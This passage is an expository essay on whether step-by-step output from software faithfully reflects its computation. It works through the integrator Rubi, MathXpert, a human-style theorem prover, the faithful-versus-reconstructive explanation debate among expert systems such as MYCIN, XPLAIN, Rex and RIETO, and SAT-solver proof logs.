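Rubi's website describes the rules as a decision tree based on the form of the integrand. *Software for indefinite integration* (Norman and Jeffrey, 2024) instead describes a database of rules that depends on Mathematica's pattern matcher to find the one that fits. Rich had planned to turn the database into a real decision tree, "in effect a giant nest of 'if' statements", but he died in 2023 with that work unfinished. So the tree describes how the rules divide up the possible integrands, not how the program is built.

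Each rule replaces an integral of a certain form with an answer or with simpler integrals, and each has conditions. Jeffrey and Rich, in *Reducing expression size using rule-based integration* (2010), separate the conditions that make a rule mathematically valid from those that make it useful. They print nine rules for integrals of the form

∫ (a + bx)^m (c + dx)^n dx,

where m and n are whole numbers, possibly negative. These are enough to work through a short example, ∫ x/(1 + x)⁴ dx. To fit the pattern, take a = b = 1 and m = −4 for the factor 1 + x, and c = 0, d = 1 and n = 1 for the factor x.

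1. Rule 8 lowers a positive exponent n by one. For the rule to be valid, neither bc − ad nor m + n + 1 can be zero, and here they are −1 and −2. The example also meets the conditions for usefulness, one of which is that 2n + m + 1 is negative or m + n + 1 is positive. The rule gives −x/(2(1 + x)³) + ½ ∫ (1 + x)⁻⁴ dx.
2. Rule 2 integrates a power of a + bx, provided the exponent isn't −1. It turns the remaining integral into −1/(3(1 + x)³).

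Together these give −(3x + 1)/(6(1 + x)³).

Rule 9 would also have been valid. It raises a negative exponent, so it would have turned (1 + x)⁻⁴ into (1 + x)⁻³ and led, after one more rule, to x²(x + 3)/(6(1 + x)³). This differs from the first answer by the constant 1/6. SAINT might have kept both routes open, but Rubi's rules exclude the second because the example doesn't meet rule 9's conditions for usefulness.

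Jeffrey and Rich chose these conditions by experiment. They integrated xᵐ/(a + bx)¹² for a range of values of m under different strategies and measured the size of each answer. One strategy always lowered positive exponents, and another raised negative ones. The best results came from switching between them, so that the rules move m towards 0 when it is 5 or less and towards 10 when it is more. At m = 10, one rule finishes the job:

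∫ x¹⁰/(1 + x)¹² dx = x¹¹/(11(1 + x)¹¹).

This is why Rubi has so few dead ends to leave out of its steps. Its developers had already done much of the searching when they wrote the rules, and they recorded the results as conditions on when each rule applies. When the program runs, it usually applies the one rule that fits and doesn't go back. The steps are faithful, but they don't show the reason for choosing rule 8 over rule 9, which comes from an experiment somebody did years earlier.

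Jeffrey and Rich wanted at most one rule to fit any integral, but they note that they kept rule 6, a special case of rule 9, for convenience. Norman and Jeffrey add that the order of the rules can affect performance, and that some of the test integrals send Rubi into an endless loop.

#### What the Steps command shows

According to Rubi's instructions, the `Steps` command shows the formula for each rule used in an integration in red and each intermediate result in blue. Clicking a triangle beside a formula shows the complete rule, with its number and conditions. A button copies the steps as Rubi collected them while integrating, so the display comes from the computation itself.

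Rubi shows the user the conditions of the rules that succeeded, but not the rules it considered and rejected or the work of matching a rule to an integrand. Matching is harder than it looks, because a pattern such as a + bxⁿ has to fit 3x² + 5, 5 + 3x² and even plain x, with a = 0 and b = n = 1. Norman and Jeffrey found that one rule could stand for well over a thousand separate cases. A single displayed step can also involve a small search. If a pattern contains two powers of x and one exponent must be twice the other, the matcher may assign them the wrong way round, fail the test and have to swap them.

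Mathematica also simplifies the integrand before any rule applies, for example by turning x·x into x². The rules rely on about 8,000 lines of supporting code, of which some 800 carry out substitutions, and some of this code calls Mathematica's general simplifier. Norman and Jeffrey write that they can't yet tell how much of Rubi's success comes from its own rules and how much from Mathematica. While moving the rules to another computer-algebra system, they also annotated the originals so that Mathematica reports every rewrite it makes, which helps them spot any that their own version misses. The resulting trace shows detail that `Steps` leaves out, even at the level of rules.

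The display also doesn't show where a rule came from. Rich, Scheibe and Abbasi (2018), in *Rule-based integration*, give a good example, an integral that Rubi solves in three displayed rules. The first substitutes u = tan x, which leaves

∫ (1 + u)/((2 − u)√(1 + u³)) du.

The second rule replaces this with 2 ∫ dv/(9 − v²), where v = (1 + u)²/√(1 + u³). The third integrates 1/(9 − v²) to ⅓ arctanh(v/3). The first and third rules are familiar from calculus courses, but few readers would think of the second. Readers can confirm it by differentiating v and simplifying, so they can trust the step without knowing how anyone found it. Some of Rubi's rules come from published tables of integrals, and its developers worked out many others themselves.

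Unlike Wolfram|Alpha, Rubi applies the fundamental theorem to definite integrals without first checking for discontinuities. Rubi's instructions give an example where this fails. For 1/(1 − x²) from 0 to 2, Rubi returns arctanh(2), although the integral has no value because the function goes to infinity at x = 1. A display of the rules would show how Rubi found the antiderivative, and each rule could be correct, but the answer would still be wrong because Rubi never checked for the discontinuity.

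### MathXpert and its side conditions

Michael Beeson, of San Jose State University, took particular care with such conditions when he wrote MathXpert, a program for students of algebra, trigonometry and calculus. Three of his design principles were that the program should show all its steps (*glass box*), solve problems by the methods a student would use (*cognitive fidelity*), and never produce a false result (*correctness*).

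A program can satisfy one of the first two principles without the other. If SymPy printed its calculation with resultants, it would be a glass box, but few students could use it. Wolfram|Alpha's step programs use a student's methods, but their steps don't show what the main engine did. MathXpert's steps are both faithful and readable because one program has to satisfy both principles.

#### One program at several grains

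In *MathXpert*, Beeson illustrates the program with the equation 3x + 2 = 11. The student selects the 2 and chooses "subtract ? from both sides" from a menu. MathXpert carries out the operation and writes the next line. The menu lists only correct operations, so a student who believes that ln(x + y) equals ln x + ln y will not find that rule there. A student who gets stuck can ask for a hint or a single step, or have the program finish the solution from the current line.

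The size of MathXpert's steps depends on the topic. Under "linear equations (beginners)", the first step turns 3x + 2 = 11 into 3x + 2 − 2 = 11 − 2. Under "linear equations (practice)", the first step gives 3x = 9, and an advanced topic may solve the whole equation in one step. MathXpert controls this with what Beeson calls a user model, which labels each of about 1,600 operations as well known, known, being learned or unknown. When adding something to both sides is still being learned, the program leaves the result unsimplified. In beginners' algebra, the one-step solution is labelled "unknown", so the program doesn't use it.

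So the labels change both the operations the program performs and what it prints. When MathXpert displays finer steps, it also computes in finer steps, so the displayed steps can be faithful at each setting. Wolfram|Alpha's expandable steps instead add detail to a solution that a separate program wrote.

Beeson first planned to fit the labels to each student and update them as the student improved. When he tried this, the models became "unbalanced" and the solutions mixed one or two big steps with many tiny ones. He decided instead to model an ideal student who knows everything needed for the topic but not the topic itself, much as a teacher does when preparing a lesson.

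Some steps remain opaque at every setting Beeson describes. In his example of an advanced integral, the program finds the partial fractions in a single step. For 1/(x³ + x), this would mean going directly to 1/x − x/(x² + 1), without showing the unknown constants A, B and C or the comparison of coefficients. Beeson leaves this algebra out because he thinks it distracts a student who is learning to integrate, and he calls the result a black box inside the glass box. The step is still faithful, since the program needs the partial fractions to get its answer, but it doesn't show a student how to find them.

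#### Dividing by zero

If a program with the rules b/b = 1 and 0/b = 0 divides both sides of the equation b = 0 by b, it will produce 1 = 0. Both rules are valid as long as b isn't zero, but the program has not recorded this *side condition*, which the original equation contradicts. MathXpert shows the student a message about division by zero and does not continue.

Beeson's second example is the integral of 1/x from −1 to 1, which is undefined because 1/x is unbounded near x = 0. The antiderivative, ln|x|, is zero at both limits, so subtracting gives the wrong answer of zero. The side condition is that the function must be continuous between the limits, the same condition that Rubi leaves unchecked for 1/(1 − x²). Beeson wrote around 2001 that every other computer-algebra system broke the correctness principle somewhere. He offers no survey to support this broad claim, but these two examples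 are easy to try on any system.

Beeson built a small theorem prover into MathXpert to keep track of side conditions. Suppose a student applies an operation that is valid only when x is at least zero, such as replacing √(x²) with x. If x is 2, the prover confirms the condition and the program allows the operation. If x is −2, the prover refutes it and the program blocks the operation. If x is an unspecified parameter, the program may allow the operation and add x ≥ 0 to its list of assumptions. Similarly, it solves ax = 1 by returning x = 1/a and assuming that a isn't zero. When x is the unknown in an equation, however, the program doesn't assume x ≥ 0, because that would lose any negative solutions.

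The student normally sees none of this, although a menu command displays the current assumptions. Beeson says this is because mathematics teaching doesn't usually spell them out. In his introduction to MathXpert, he adds that because the prover is more or less invisible, it can use techniques that no calculus student would know, such as non-standard analysis, a rigorous theory of infinitely small numbers, which it uses for limits. Cognitive fidelity therefore applies to the steps on the screen but not to the prover that decides whether to allow them.

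The displayed steps are still faithful despite the omission, since every operation shown took place and the answer depended on it. But the answer also depended on the omitted checks, because the program would have stopped if one had failed. Someone who copies the method by hand from only the steps for b ≠ 0 may well divide by zero on the next problem.

#### Does it help to see the steps?

Beeson reports an experiment in an Estonian high school, where two of four calculus classes could use MathXpert after school. The lowest final exam score was 79% in those two classes and 12% in the other two. Beeson gives no averages and doesn't explain how the school chose the classes. The program also offers hints and prevents mistakes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the steps.

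Hosein, Aczel and colleagues (2008) came closer to isolating it in *Comparison of black-box, glass-box and open-box software for aiding conceptual understanding*. They programmed a standard algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity subject to several limits. One version showed only the answer, one showed the steps, and one let the student make a choice at each step. The 32 students' average scores out of 15 were 7.68, 6.77 and 6.80 respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Students who used the software to try out different numbers did better on the harder questions than those who didn't. More of the students with the answer-only version tried out different numbers (73%, against 64% and 40%), but this difference wasn't significant either.

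With about ten students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It also tested students' understanding while the software did the calculation. Hosein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students who had used a calculator that shows its steps did better on a pen-and-paper test of procedures. Faithful steps may help students more with carrying out a method than with understanding what its result means.

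### A theorem prover that writes up its own moves

Theorem provers changed in much the same way as integrators, as Ganesalingam and Gowers (2013) describe in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output*. Newell and Simon based their 1956 Logic Theory Machine on heuristics they had noticed while trying to prove theorems themselves. Robinson's *resolution* method later replaced most such heuristics with a single rule of inference. Resolution was much more effective, but it required translating statements into a form that is hard to read, and people often couldn't follow the proofs.

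Ganesalingam and Gowers returned to the older approach with a program that proves elementary results, mostly about metric spaces (sets with a notion of distance between points). It works through moves a mathematician might make, such as expanding a definition or applying a hypothesis, in a fixed order of priority. It then turns the moves into English sentences.

In one of their examples, f is an injection, a function that never sends two different inputs to the same output. The program has to prove that anything in both f(A) and f(B) is also in f(A ∩ B). It takes an element x of both and expands the definitions, which gives a y in A and a z in B with f(y) = x and f(z) = x. Since f is an injection, y = z. In the write-up, the remaining goal is then to find some u in both A and B with f(u) = x, and the proof ends with "setting u = y, we are done".

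The goal appears in the text before the program has chosen u, so a reader can see what the program was searching for and when it found it. Many published proofs would begin with the right choice without explaining where it came from. Ganesalingam and Gowers complain that mathematicians routinely write papers in a style that seems designed to hide how they discovered their ideas. The program's last sentence, however, doesn't explain why y belongs to B, which it must to be a valid choice. The reader has to work out that y is in B because y = z and z is in B.

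The program's developers had to restrict it to far fewer methods of proof than modern provers use so that it could produce such write-ups. This makes each problem harder for it, and it solves nothing that existing provers can't. They argue that it couldn't produce human-style output without closely mirroring the way mathematicians think. This seems too strong as a general claim, since Wolfram|Alpha prints human-style solutions even though its engine reaches answers in a quite different way. But it fairly describes their own program, which has no separate solution to write up.

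Ganesalingam and Gowers also tested the output on readers. According to *Ganesalingam and Gowers on automated theorem proving*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gowers used his blog in March 2013 to ask for opinions on several answers to the same problems, without explicitly revealing that a program had written some of them. The published paper, *A Fully Automatic Theorem Prover with Human-Style Output* (2016), describes the program's solutions as hard to distinguish from what a human mathematician might write. This is evidence that the solutions are plausible, but it can't show that they are faithful, because a well-written reconstruction could have passed the same test. The evidence for faithfulness comes from how the program works.

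### Coverage, speed and the size of answers

Readable steps clearly made the theorem prover much less powerful, but this tradeoff is much less obvious for integration. In 2010, Jeffrey and Rich compared Rubi with Maple and Mathematica on 7,927 problems, judging each answer against the simplest one they could find in tables or by hand. They called a result "messy" if it was correct but much too long, and "inconclusive" if the system gave no answer within 60 seconds or they couldn't verify the answer. For example, the best answer for 5x⁴/(1 + x)⁶ is x⁵/(1 + x)⁵, and a messy one is a sum of five fractions.

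| System | Optimal | Messy | Inconclusive | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubi (1,377 rules) | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Mathematica | 76.2% | 22.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Maple | 62.0% | 27.4% | 7.9% | 2.7% |

If we count messy answers as correct, Rubi and Mathematica both solved about 99% of the problems and differed mainly in the length of their answers. (The paper's graphs of answer size used Mathematica 7 and Maple 13.) Rubi was also about ten times as fast as Mathematica on these problems. Rich and Jeffrey acknowledge that Rubi's near-perfect score is no surprise, because Rich had developed Rubi using the same problems.

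Later tests have a milder form of the same bias. Abbasi (2025), a co-author of the 2018 paper on Rubi, lists a series of comparisons in *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests*. The summer 2022 version used 85,483 integrals in 210 files, 208 of which came from Rubi's own test suite. The summer 2023 tests verified antiderivatives only for Mathematica, Rubi and Maple.

The fairest comparison uses the part of the suite that other people wrote, which includes problems from calculus textbooks. In one set of results, Rubi solved 98.3% of these 1,892 problems, almost as many as Mathematica, which solved 98.7%. FriCAS solved 94.3%, Maple 92.2% and SymPy 71.8%. The list of systems matches Abbasi's tests of April 2020, which used Rubi 4.16.1, Mathematica 12.1, Maple 2020 and SymPy 1.5.

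Rubi's answers can be much shorter. For the integral with the strange second rule, Rich and colleagues count 25 symbols and numbers in Rubi's answer. Mathematica 11.3's answer has 290 and includes complex numbers. Jeffrey and Rich think working in small steps is part of the reason. A program that applies a rule one step at a time can look for a shortcut after each step, while a general formula that applies the same rule m times at once will miss any special case along the way. But the step-by-step program may have to solve the same smaller integral several times.

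Rubi's *Integration Test Problems* suggests allowing several hours to run the full suite of over 72,000 problems in Rubi and several days in Mathematica.

Jeffrey and Rich concede that the general algorithms in Maple and Mathematica can solve large problems that Rubi could not solve in 2010.

The greatest drawback is probably the human labour. Rich spent more than 15 years on the rules and left few comments in the supporting code. Rubi's current maintainers regard it as frozen, so anyone who wants to develop it further has to start a new project. Norman and Jeffrey have been trying to run the rules in Reduce, another computer-algebra system. They expected the main task to be matching several thousand patterns efficiently, but much of the work was reproducing the parts of Mathematica that the rules depend on. At the time of their 2024 paper, their best attempt gave proper answers to just under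 7% of the test cases. They attributed this mainly to gaps and bugs in those parts.

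## The dispute over whether an explanation should follow the trace

Researchers were already arguing in the 1980s about faithful explanations from expert systems, some of which advised doctors. A doctor who is responsible for a treatment wants reasons before accepting a program's advice. Early systems took their reasons from stored messages or from their own rules and traces, and users often found the resulting explanations hard to follow. Some researchers responded by keeping more knowledge in the system that produced the answer, while others used a second program to explain it.

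### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, an expert system from the early 1970s, diagnosed infectious diseases and recommended treatment. According to Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, it is reputed to be the first expert system that could really explain itself. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, like this made-up and simplified one: if an organism is Gram-positive (it keeps a violet laboratory stain), has round cells and grows in pairs, then it is probably a pneumococcus.

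MYCIN worked backwards. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with an identity in their conclusion, then tried to establish each condition, either through other rules or by asking the doctor. If it asked for the shape of ORGANISM-1, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then replied that the shape would help determine the kind of organism, and printed our rule in English, with shape among the conditions and the kind of organism in the conclusion. Once MYCIN had concluded that ORGANISM-1 was a pneumococcus, the doctor could type HOW to get the rules that led to that conclusion.

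These answers are faithful at the level of whole rules. MYCIN was working on that rule when it asked about shape, and if the doctor had reported rod-shaped cells, the rule would not have led to pneumococcus.

However, each answer covered a single rule, so a doctor who wanted the whole argument had to piece it together. Lacave and Diez write that long chains of rules rarely made a coherent argument. They also doubt that users understood how the rules were linked, because the answers mixed different kinds of knowledge, such as general rules and facts about the current case. A successor, NEOMYCIN, stored its diagnostic strategy separately, as rules about how to use the other rules, so that it could explain its plan as well as its individual inferences. The explanation of the plan still came from the engine's own workings, but at a more general level.

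### XPLAIN and the reasons behind the code

A complete trace can also leave out what the user most wants to know. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, showed this with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. A useful dose of digitalis is only slightly smaller than a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to the drug than others. The program checked for signs of sensitivity and lowered the dose when it found any.

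The program could turn its code and its trace into English. For a patient with myxedema, a thyroid condition, it reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to the reasons for reduction. Three of these four steps are bookkeeping. A doctor wouldn't think of them as steps, but the programmer had to include them so that the program would later have a record of why it had reduced the dose. The report also doesn't make clear that the dose will go down.

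In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say aloud any questions that occurred to them. Some asked how it calculated a figure, and the program could explain that. But when one asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?", Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program couldn't give this reason because its programmers had used their medical knowledge to decide what the code should do, but the code worked without containing that knowledge. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

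His solution, XPLAIN, was a system that wrote the advisor's code itself and kept a record of its reasons. It worked as follows:

1. The developers supplied a *domain model*, a network of causes and effects. In this network, high calcium, low potassium and extra digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.
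2. They also supplied *domain principles*, which are general methods with a pattern that determines where they apply. One principle concerned avoiding drug poisoning. Its pattern was any finding that causes a dangerous change which the drug also causes, and its method was to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding and otherwise to maintain it.
3. An automatic programmer, the *writer*, started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it into smaller goals. When it reached "anticipate toxicity", it compared the pattern with the domain model, found that high calcium and low potassium both matched, and wrote a separate instruction for each.
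4. The writer went on dividing goals until it reached built-in operations such as addition. It saved the whole tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure.

When the new program asks for the patient's potassium level and the doctor types "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and prints the goal above it, the causal facts that matched the pattern, and the resulting instruction. The doctor learns that the program reduces the digitalis dose when potassium is low because low potassium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect. If the doctor then asks why about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium. Labels on the steps of each method separate medical decisions from bookkeeping, so XPLAIN can leave the bookkeeping out of its explanations.

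XPLAIN's explanations faithfully record how the program was written, while an ordinary trace records what the program did for a particular patient. For example, the advisor doesn't use the fact that low potassium affects the heart's rhythm while treating a patient. Deleting that fact from the domain model after the writer had finished would leave the next patient's dose the same. If we deleted it beforehand, the writer would find no match for potassium and would never produce the instruction. A doctor deciding whether the method is sound probably needs to know how the program was written more than what it did for one patient.

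Developers still had to supply XPLAIN's principles by hand, and Swartout's sample answers give reasons for reducing the dose but not for the size of the reduction. XPLAIN's writer reproduced major parts of the old advisor, but not all of it. Swartout also set aside recovery from dead ends, so the tree contains no abandoned attempts. A writer that had to search for a workable design would leave a much messier record that someone would have to prune.

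### Fidelity as a requirement

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, list fidelity first among nine characteristics of a good explanation facility. Following Swartout, they hold that to earn trust, "an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning". To ensure this, the facility must generate its text from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems. They rule out text that a programmer writes in advance, because the system will change and nobody can guarantee the text will still match its behaviour. Swartout had objected to stored messages for the same reason, since people can edit the code and the message separately.

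An explanation can be faithful in this sense without printing the trace. Moore and Paris worked on the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which has a separate planner for explanations. One program built with it advises people on the style of their Lisp code. It might recommend replacing the command SETQ with the more general SETF. Its knowledge base contains many differences between the two, but the planner selects the one relevant to the user's goal of making the code easier to maintain, which is that SETF can assign values to more kinds of storage location. If the system's record of the user suggests that a term is unfamiliar, the planner adds a definition. The explanation is selective and meant to persuade, but its content comes from the program's own knowledge.

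An explanation that draws on the same knowledge as the system can still be unfaithful. Suppose two MYCIN rules both lead to the conclusion that ORGANISM-1 is a pneumococcus, and MYCIN used only one of them. An explanation generated from the other would misreport the run, even though both rules are in the knowledge base. Moore and Paris partly address this by including an execution history among the sources that an explanation facility needs. But their rule against prewritten text only guards against a mismatch between the explanation and the system's knowledge.

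### Rex and the second line of argument

Wick and Thompson (1992) take the opposing position in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, as they had in a 1989 conference paper. They complain that most explanations are little more than traces, which suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than its users. They argue that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and bring in additional knowledge, so producing one is a complex problem in its own right.

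This leads to a distinction between the *line of reasoning*, which the expert system follows to reach its answer, and the *line of explanation*, which a separate process constructs for the user. Paris had helped to draw this distinction in a 1988 workshop paper with Wick and Thompson. In the traditional approach, the line of explanation is an edited version of the line of reasoning, but in Wick and Thompson's approach the two can differ considerably.

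They built a prototype called Rex to put this into practice. Lacave and Diez describe four stages:

1. The expert system solves the problem in its usual way and passes on a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which clues may go further, given the restrictions of the problem.
3. An explanation module, which has its own body of knowledge, looks for an argument that justifies the remaining clues.
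4. Another module turns the argument into English.

If a digitalis program that gets its doses from statistics on past patients used Rex's design, its explanations would preserve only part of the original reasoning. Suppose the filter passes on three clues: high calcium, normal potassium and a reduced dose. The explanation module would build its argument from textbook knowledge that links calcium to heart rhythm and heart rhythm to the danger of digitalis. The clues would accurately describe the run, and the medical argument linking the patient's findings to the dose would be valid, but the engine would not have used that argument.

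How much of the original reasoning Rex keeps therefore depends on the filter. The explanation resembles a pruned trace if most of the clues get through and the explanation module adds little, but if only the patient's data and the recommended dose get through, everything between them is a reconstruction. A reader would have to know the filter's settings to judge how closely a particular explanation follows the trace.

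Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, describes the explanation module's job as "reconstructing plausible connections" between the parts of the reasoning it can observe. He credits XPLAIN with excellent explanations but thinks they, too, suit engineers best. He argues that reconstruction would let developers worry less about whether users will understand the engine's method. If that method is too complicated, the system could explain the solution using an easier one, as Wolfram|Alpha later did for integrals.

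Wick was reporting on a 1993 workshop. Participants at similar meetings in 1988 and 1990 had argued heatedly over whether explanation was a task on the same level as solving the problem, but by 1993 most agreed that it was. They also concluded that the engine's method matters mainly for comparative questions, such as what would have happened with different data or why the system didn't choose another answer. They thought reconstruction could answer even these for some users. Wick advocated reconstruction, and this is his own summary, so it is better evidence of where the field was heading than of which side was right.

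### An explanation that doesn't need the engine

Kühn and Birk (1993), at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, took the idea further in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*. A lathe shapes metal by spinning it against a cutting tool, and a production plan lists the cuts in order, with the tool, speed and other settings for each. Their program, RIETO, explains such a plan without using information about how the plan was produced.

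Suppose a plan specifies a rough cut in cast iron with a feed of 0.6 mm, which is how far the tool advances with each turn. If the user asks why, RIETO collects every rule in its knowledge base whose conclusion concerns the feed. It discards the rules that don't apply to this workpiece, then those that the plan doesn't satisfy. One recommendation for this kind of cut is to keep the feed below 0.8 mm and the cutting speed below a stated limit. RIETO checks both settings, even though the user asked about only one, so that it doesn't justify one setting with a rule that the other breaks. If several rules remain, it shows the most specific. The user can then ask for the reason behind the rule, here excessive tool wear, or for its source, such as a textbook or an interview with an expert.

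With a feed of 0.9 mm, this rule would no longer support the plan. If RIETO finds no other support, it reports that it can't justify the value and lists the rules that recommend something different. MYCIN's HOW command couldn't do this because it only showed the rules that had led to the answer, even if the answer was bad.

RIETO would give the same explanation for a plan whether a program, an expert or the user had drawn it up, so the explanation is about the plan and can't be evidence of how anyone produced it. RIETO also shows that a system can meet one part of the fidelity requirement without meeting the rest. It uses the same knowledge base as the problem solver, as Moore and Paris demand, but it doesn't use the solver's reasoning. Instead, it prints informal text that people stored while collecting the knowledge.

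Kühn and Birk ask whether an explanation that does not follow the solver's trace deceives the user. They accept the objection for developers, who need a trace to verify that the solver applies its knowledge correctly. They argue that end users mainly need an accurate assessment of the proposed plan, and that an explanation independent of the solver can provide one because it is free to include criticism of the plan.

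This argument is strong, but RIETO is less independent than the argument implies. The program starts from the proposed plan and looks for rules that support it. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that this biases the program towards the plan, although they later describe reconstructive explanation as unbiased by the solver. If one rule supports a feed and another opposes it, a "why" question brings up only the supporting rule. To see the opposing rule, the user has to propose a different feed and ask why not, or request everything RIETO has on the subject. RIETO also shares its knowledge base with the solver, so if someone copied a feed limit wrongly from a catalogue, the solver may choose a bad feed and RIETO will find a rule that supports it.

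A second program is a better check if it derives the answer independently, as Wolfram|Alpha's step generators for integrals do, because a program given the answer to justify is more likely to find a justification.

### Human experts also reconstruct

Wick's most appealing argument is that human explanations may be so good partly because experts aren't limited to retracing how they solved a problem. They can't remember many of the details, so when someone asks, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks.

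A mathematics lecturer might integrate 1/(x³ + x) by rewriting it as x⁻³/(1 + x⁻²). The numerator is −½ times the derivative of the denominator, so the integral is −½ ln(1 + x⁻²), which equals ln|x| − ½ ln(x² + 1). The lecturer may still explain the answer to the class using the method of partial fractions, which works on more problems, and no student would feel misled.

But the example of the lecturer shows only that reconstruction is natural and often good teaching, not that a listener can learn from it how the lecturer's mind, or a program, works. Lecturers reconstruct partly because they can't remember all of their thinking. A program can record every operation, so a developer who gives it the same limitation should have a reason beyond the fact that people have it.

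The comparison with a human consultant is also weak because, with Rex, the medical knowledge may exist only in the explanation module. A heart specialist who explains a dose by describing the effect of calcium is the same person who chose the dose. Even if the specialist didn't consciously think about calcium at the time, someone who can give that explanation will probably watch for high calcium in the next patient.

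Suppose a fault makes a digitalis program skip its potassium check. A patient arrives with high calcium and normal potassium, and the program correctly reduces the dose for calcium. A separate module, working from a textbook, generates an explanation stating that both minerals matter, that potassium is normal and that calcium is high. Every statement is true, but the explanation gives the doctor good reason to expect the program to reduce the dose for a patient with low potassium, which it won't do. A trace would contain no potassium check, but the doctor would have to notice its absence. This failure is less likely in XPLAIN because the same domain principle produces both the instruction and its justification.

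### What fidelity is good for

Moore and Paris argue for fidelity by saying that users will trust an explanation only if it reflects the system's reasoning. This is doubtful as a claim about how users behave, since they usually can't tell a faithful explanation from a good reconstruction. It makes more sense as a claim about when their trust is justified, because a faithful explanation that users can understand gives them information about the system they are deciding whether to trust.

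Traces tend to fail that last condition. The Digitalis Advisor's four steps for myxedema are an accurate record, but they would tell most doctors almost nothing. Removing the bookkeeping would leave "set the factor of reduction to 0.67", which is clearer but still gives no reason. Swartout also tried describing the program at a higher level, but the result listed the sensitivities it checks without saying what it does about them. He concluded that descriptions of the code are bound to be too abstract or too specific, because the reasoning in between took place in the programmer's head.

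Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four purposes of explanations in medical systems. An explanation must follow the program's actual reasoning if it is meant to let developers look for errors in that reasoning or to assure users that it is logical. It doesn't have to if it is meant to teach users about an unfamiliar subject or persuade them to accept unexpected advice.

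The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wick and Thompson were right that a trace is a poor explanation for most users, but Moore and Paris were also right that an explanation built from other knowledge is weaker evidence about the system. XPLAIN shows that a system can sometimes give readable reasons without a second problem-solver, but only if its developers plan for this from the start. Rex's greatest practical advantage is probably that it could work with an expert system whose developers had not planned for this. Few systems followed either example, and in 2004 Lacave and Diez found that most expert systems gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had.

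### Would a label be enough?

If the objection to reconstruction is that it misleads people, a system could print "This is one way to justify the answer; the program may have found it differently" above the steps. The explanation would then make no false claim about how the program found the answer. This label seems to be enough for a student, and for a developer it is a useful reminder to look at the trace.

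The label would help a doctor using the digitalis program with the missing potassium check only slightly, because the warning is only that the program may work differently from its explanation, not that it does not check potassium. The doctor could also easily forget a general warning after reading a convincing medical argument, particularly if the same warning appears above every explanation.

Labeling each step would be more useful. Rex's clues come from the run, so a display could mark them as such and mark the connecting argument as an addition. RIETO could do something similar, because Kühn and Birk's design allows the explanation process to take the solver's trace as an optional input. The program could then show beside each rule whether the solver had used it. Users could then see which parts of the explanation are evidence about the solver and which are only arguments for the plan.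 The display would also need to list, or at least count, the rules that the solver used but the explanation didn't mention.

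## Proof logs, certificates and explanations built from them

RIETO could assess a production plan without information about where it came from, but its assessment was only as reliable as its rules. In logic and mathematics, a program can often confirm another program's answer with complete rigour, also without information about how the other program found it. It does need a certificate, which several kinds of solver now produce. However, a certificate is usually a poor explanation, and researchers have had to do much more work to extract readable steps from it.

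### Checking a refutation by hand

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, looks for a way to make a logical formula true. The formula is a list of *clauses*, each of which gives some alternatives, and at least one alternative in every clause has to hold. Here is a formula with four clauses, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

(a ∨ b), (a ∨ ¬b), (¬a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ ¬b).

A solution to a formula certifies that the formula can be satisfied, because anyone can substitute it and check that the formula comes out true. This formula has no solution, and with only two variables we could show that by trying all four combinations of true and false. A formula with a thousand variables has far too many combinations to try.

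Most modern SAT solvers use *clause learning*. They guess a value for a variable, work out what the guess forces, and turn each contradiction into a new clause that rules it out in future. On our formula, a solver might proceed like this:

1. It guesses that a is false. Then (a ∨ b) forces b to be true, and (a ∨ ¬b) forces b to be false.
2. Since a can't be false, the solver withdraws the guess and adds a new clause containing only a.
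3. With a true, (¬a ∨ b) forces b to be true and (¬a ∨ ¬b) forces it to be false. There is no guess left to withdraw, so the formula has no solution.

Solvers usually record such a result in the DRAT format, which recent SAT competitions have required. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) describes a DRAT proof as a list of clauses to add or delete. The proof ends with the empty clause, which can't be true because it has no alternatives. The proof for our formula has two lines, the clause a and the empty clause.

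To check the first line, the checker assumes the opposite, ¬a, and looks for clauses with only one alternative left. In (a ∨ b) that is b, but if b is true, (a ∨ ¬b) is false. This contradiction justifies the clause a, so the checker adds it to the formula. The empty clause requires no assumption. The clause a leaves only b in (¬a ∨ b), and a and b together make (¬a ∨ ¬b) false. The checker therefore accepts the proof, and it did not have to guess any values to do so.

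DRAT also has a more permissive rule, because some techniques in modern solvers need it. A solver may add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, as long as a formula that had a solution still has one afterward. If the whole formula is (x ∨ y), for example, the solver may add x. This doesn't follow, since x could be false and y true, but it is safe because no clause contains ¬x. So a DRAT proof can establish its conclusion even though a reader can't assume that every line follows from the original formula.

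### What the log omits

The DRAT format has no line for a guess or for a restart, when a solver drops all its current guesses but keeps the clauses it has learned. Our two-line proof therefore doesn't show that the solver began by guessing that a was false, or why it chose a before b.

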